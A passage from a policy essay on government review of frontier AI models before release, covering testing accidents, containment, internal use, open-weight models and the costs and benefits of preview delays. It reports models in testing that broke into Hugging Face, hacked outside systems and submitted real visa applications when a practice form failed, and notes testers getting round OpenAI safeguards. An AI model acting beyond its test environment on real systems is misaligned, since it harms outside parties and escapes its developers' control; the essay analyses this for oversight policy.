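A review just before launch cannot prevent harm that a model does while its developer is still testing it. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face in July, the Anthropic models that hacked into outside systems, and the model that sent visa applications to the State Department were all in testing at the time.

Tests of hacking ability are risky because the tester has to give the model tools and something to attack. Developers often use a version with fewer safeguards, since testers learn little about what a model could do if it refuses to attack. If the test environment has a gap, the model may then use the same tools on a real company, even if it isn't trying to escape. In the visa case, the model looked for the real form because its practice copy had failed to load.

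Even a very thorough review at release might have missed the visa applications, because Anthropic found them only after launching both Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. Officials who relied on the company's own account of its testing could not have learned about them at either launch.

Outside testing can cause the same kind of accident, as Britain's AI Security Institute found in August, so a government that wants more testing before release also needs rules for how testers contain a model. Anthropic temporarily paused outside evaluations of its models' cyber abilities and restarted them with more containment and monitoring, according to TechSpot. Business Today's *Anthropic launches Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 with lower costs* (2026) links the resumed testing with the real-world hacks. These precautions may do more to prevent another accident than a longer wait before launch, because they apply during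 testing.

Companies can also start using a model for ordinary internal work long before a review. Some Glasswing partners had been using Mythos Preview for several weeks before Anthropic announced it, and Anthropic's own staff were using it too. In the invented example, Larch asks the government about Heron on 4 January, but its engineers could have been using Heron to write code since November. If Heron damaged another company's systems in December, the 30 days of government access would begin more than four weeks too late.

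Developers have begun to publish some information about how they use models internally before release. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has separate sections on internal deployment and on whether the models could help improve AI. But OpenAI published the card on 17 November, the day it released the models. To act earlier, officials would need to hear about a model when the developer's staff start using it, and about an accident when it happens. Trump's order provides for neither, although the task force has since demanded immediate incident reports.

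### Models that nobody has to submit

Anthropic's controls on Fable work only because people use the model through servers that Anthropic or its cloud partners run. An open-weight model has no such protection once someone has downloaded it.

Chinese developers publish many of the strongest open-weight models and have no duty to show them to American officials. Developers in other countries publish open-weight models too. The French company Mistral released the weights of its Large 4 model in late October, according to The Next Web's *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (2026). The EU's AI Act applies to Mistral but did not require it to get approval before the release.

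On 1 December, Amazon released Ergo, an American open-weight model. It passed 65% of the tasks in Amazon's own coding test at a tenth of the cost of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, which passed 85%, The Rundown AI reported in *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026). The White House framework reportedly exempts such models, and Amazon did not sign the September Accord, although a report by its own researchers led the government to act against Fable 5.

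Ergo appears from its score to be well behind the best closed models, and a review designed for frontier models could reasonably leave it out. The problem will come when an open-weight model reaches the level that led Anthropic to hold back Mythos Preview. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months, between December 2026 and June 2027, and thought they might release them without safeguards against misuse. Epoch AI's estimate points to a similar date, since a model seven months ahead of the trend in April would be on trend by November.

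Anthropic found that Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was among the models that matched Fable 5's results in Amazon's report. Other models therefore still had that ability after Fable 5 went offline.

A review of closed models can therefore keep an ability from the public only until open models have it too.

### Is the delay worth it?

A delay helps only if somebody uses it to make systems safer. In Glasswing, roughly 50 partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in about eight weeks, or about 25 per partner per week. At that rate, the 20 partners in the GPT-5.6 preview would have found around 930 in 13 days. The real number is unknown and was probably lower, because many Glasswing partners maintain enormous amounts of software and were the first to search it with such a capable model.

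After a software flaw is found, somebody has to confirm it, tell the maintainers, write a patch and get users to install it. Anthropic says these later steps are now the bottleneck. Publishing a patch also creates a new danger, because attackers can use it to locate the flaw. Axios reported that Mythos wrote an exploit for an already public flaw in the Windows kernel in 31 minutes.

Suppose a partner finds a flaw on day 1 of a 13-day preview and publishes a patch on day 10. A hospital that updates its computers once a month might not install the patch until day 40. The model would reach the public on day 13, so the hospital could be exposed for almost four weeks even though the preview had worked as intended. Either a longer delay or faster updates would help the hospital, but faster updates would also protect it from models that no government has reviewed.

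The delay also harms every defender who is not a partner. Anthropic estimates that "hundreds of thousands" of organisations, researchers and maintainers will probably need the most advanced cyber tools. Glasswing had about 200 members after its June expansion, at most about one in a thousand of that number. Foreign defenders often run the same software as American organisations, but they are worse off when those organisations get access first.

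Published criteria for choosing partners would make it easier to add them quickly. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes that NIST publish such criteria after consulting the NSA and CISA, and base them on what an organisation does. A small charity that maintains widely used software might then qualify as easily as a large bank.

Most users of a frontier model are not doing security work, but they also lose out when it is unavailable. Stripe, the payments company, told Anthropic that Fable 5 had made a change across 50 million lines of code in a day, which would have taken a team more than two months by hand. This is one customer's best result and isn't typical, but a few weeks without such a model can be expensive for the companies that rely on it most.

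Releasing a safeguarded version at once spares most users much of this wait. In Anthropic's early data, fewer than 5% of Fable 5 sessions triggered its safeguards, so most users got nearly the full model on the first day. Security researchers and biologists, however, have to apply for access or put up with blocked requests, and these restrictions do not end after 13 days. The approach also depends on safeguards that hold up against skilled attackers, and British testers have repeatedly found ways around the safeguards in OpenAI's models.

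A delay is easiest to justify when a model can exploit many flaws that public models cannot, and when many defenders can use it during the delay. Mythos Preview met the first condition in April, and Glasswing went some way towards meeting the second. The case for delaying GPT-5.6 was weaker, because it was only modestly better at attacks than GPT-5.5 in some tests and only about 20 partners had access. Officials could base the length of each preview on how much the model adds to attackers' existing tools, and shorten it if defenders are not using the time. A fixed waiting period for every new model would treat Mythos Preview and GPT-5.6 alike.
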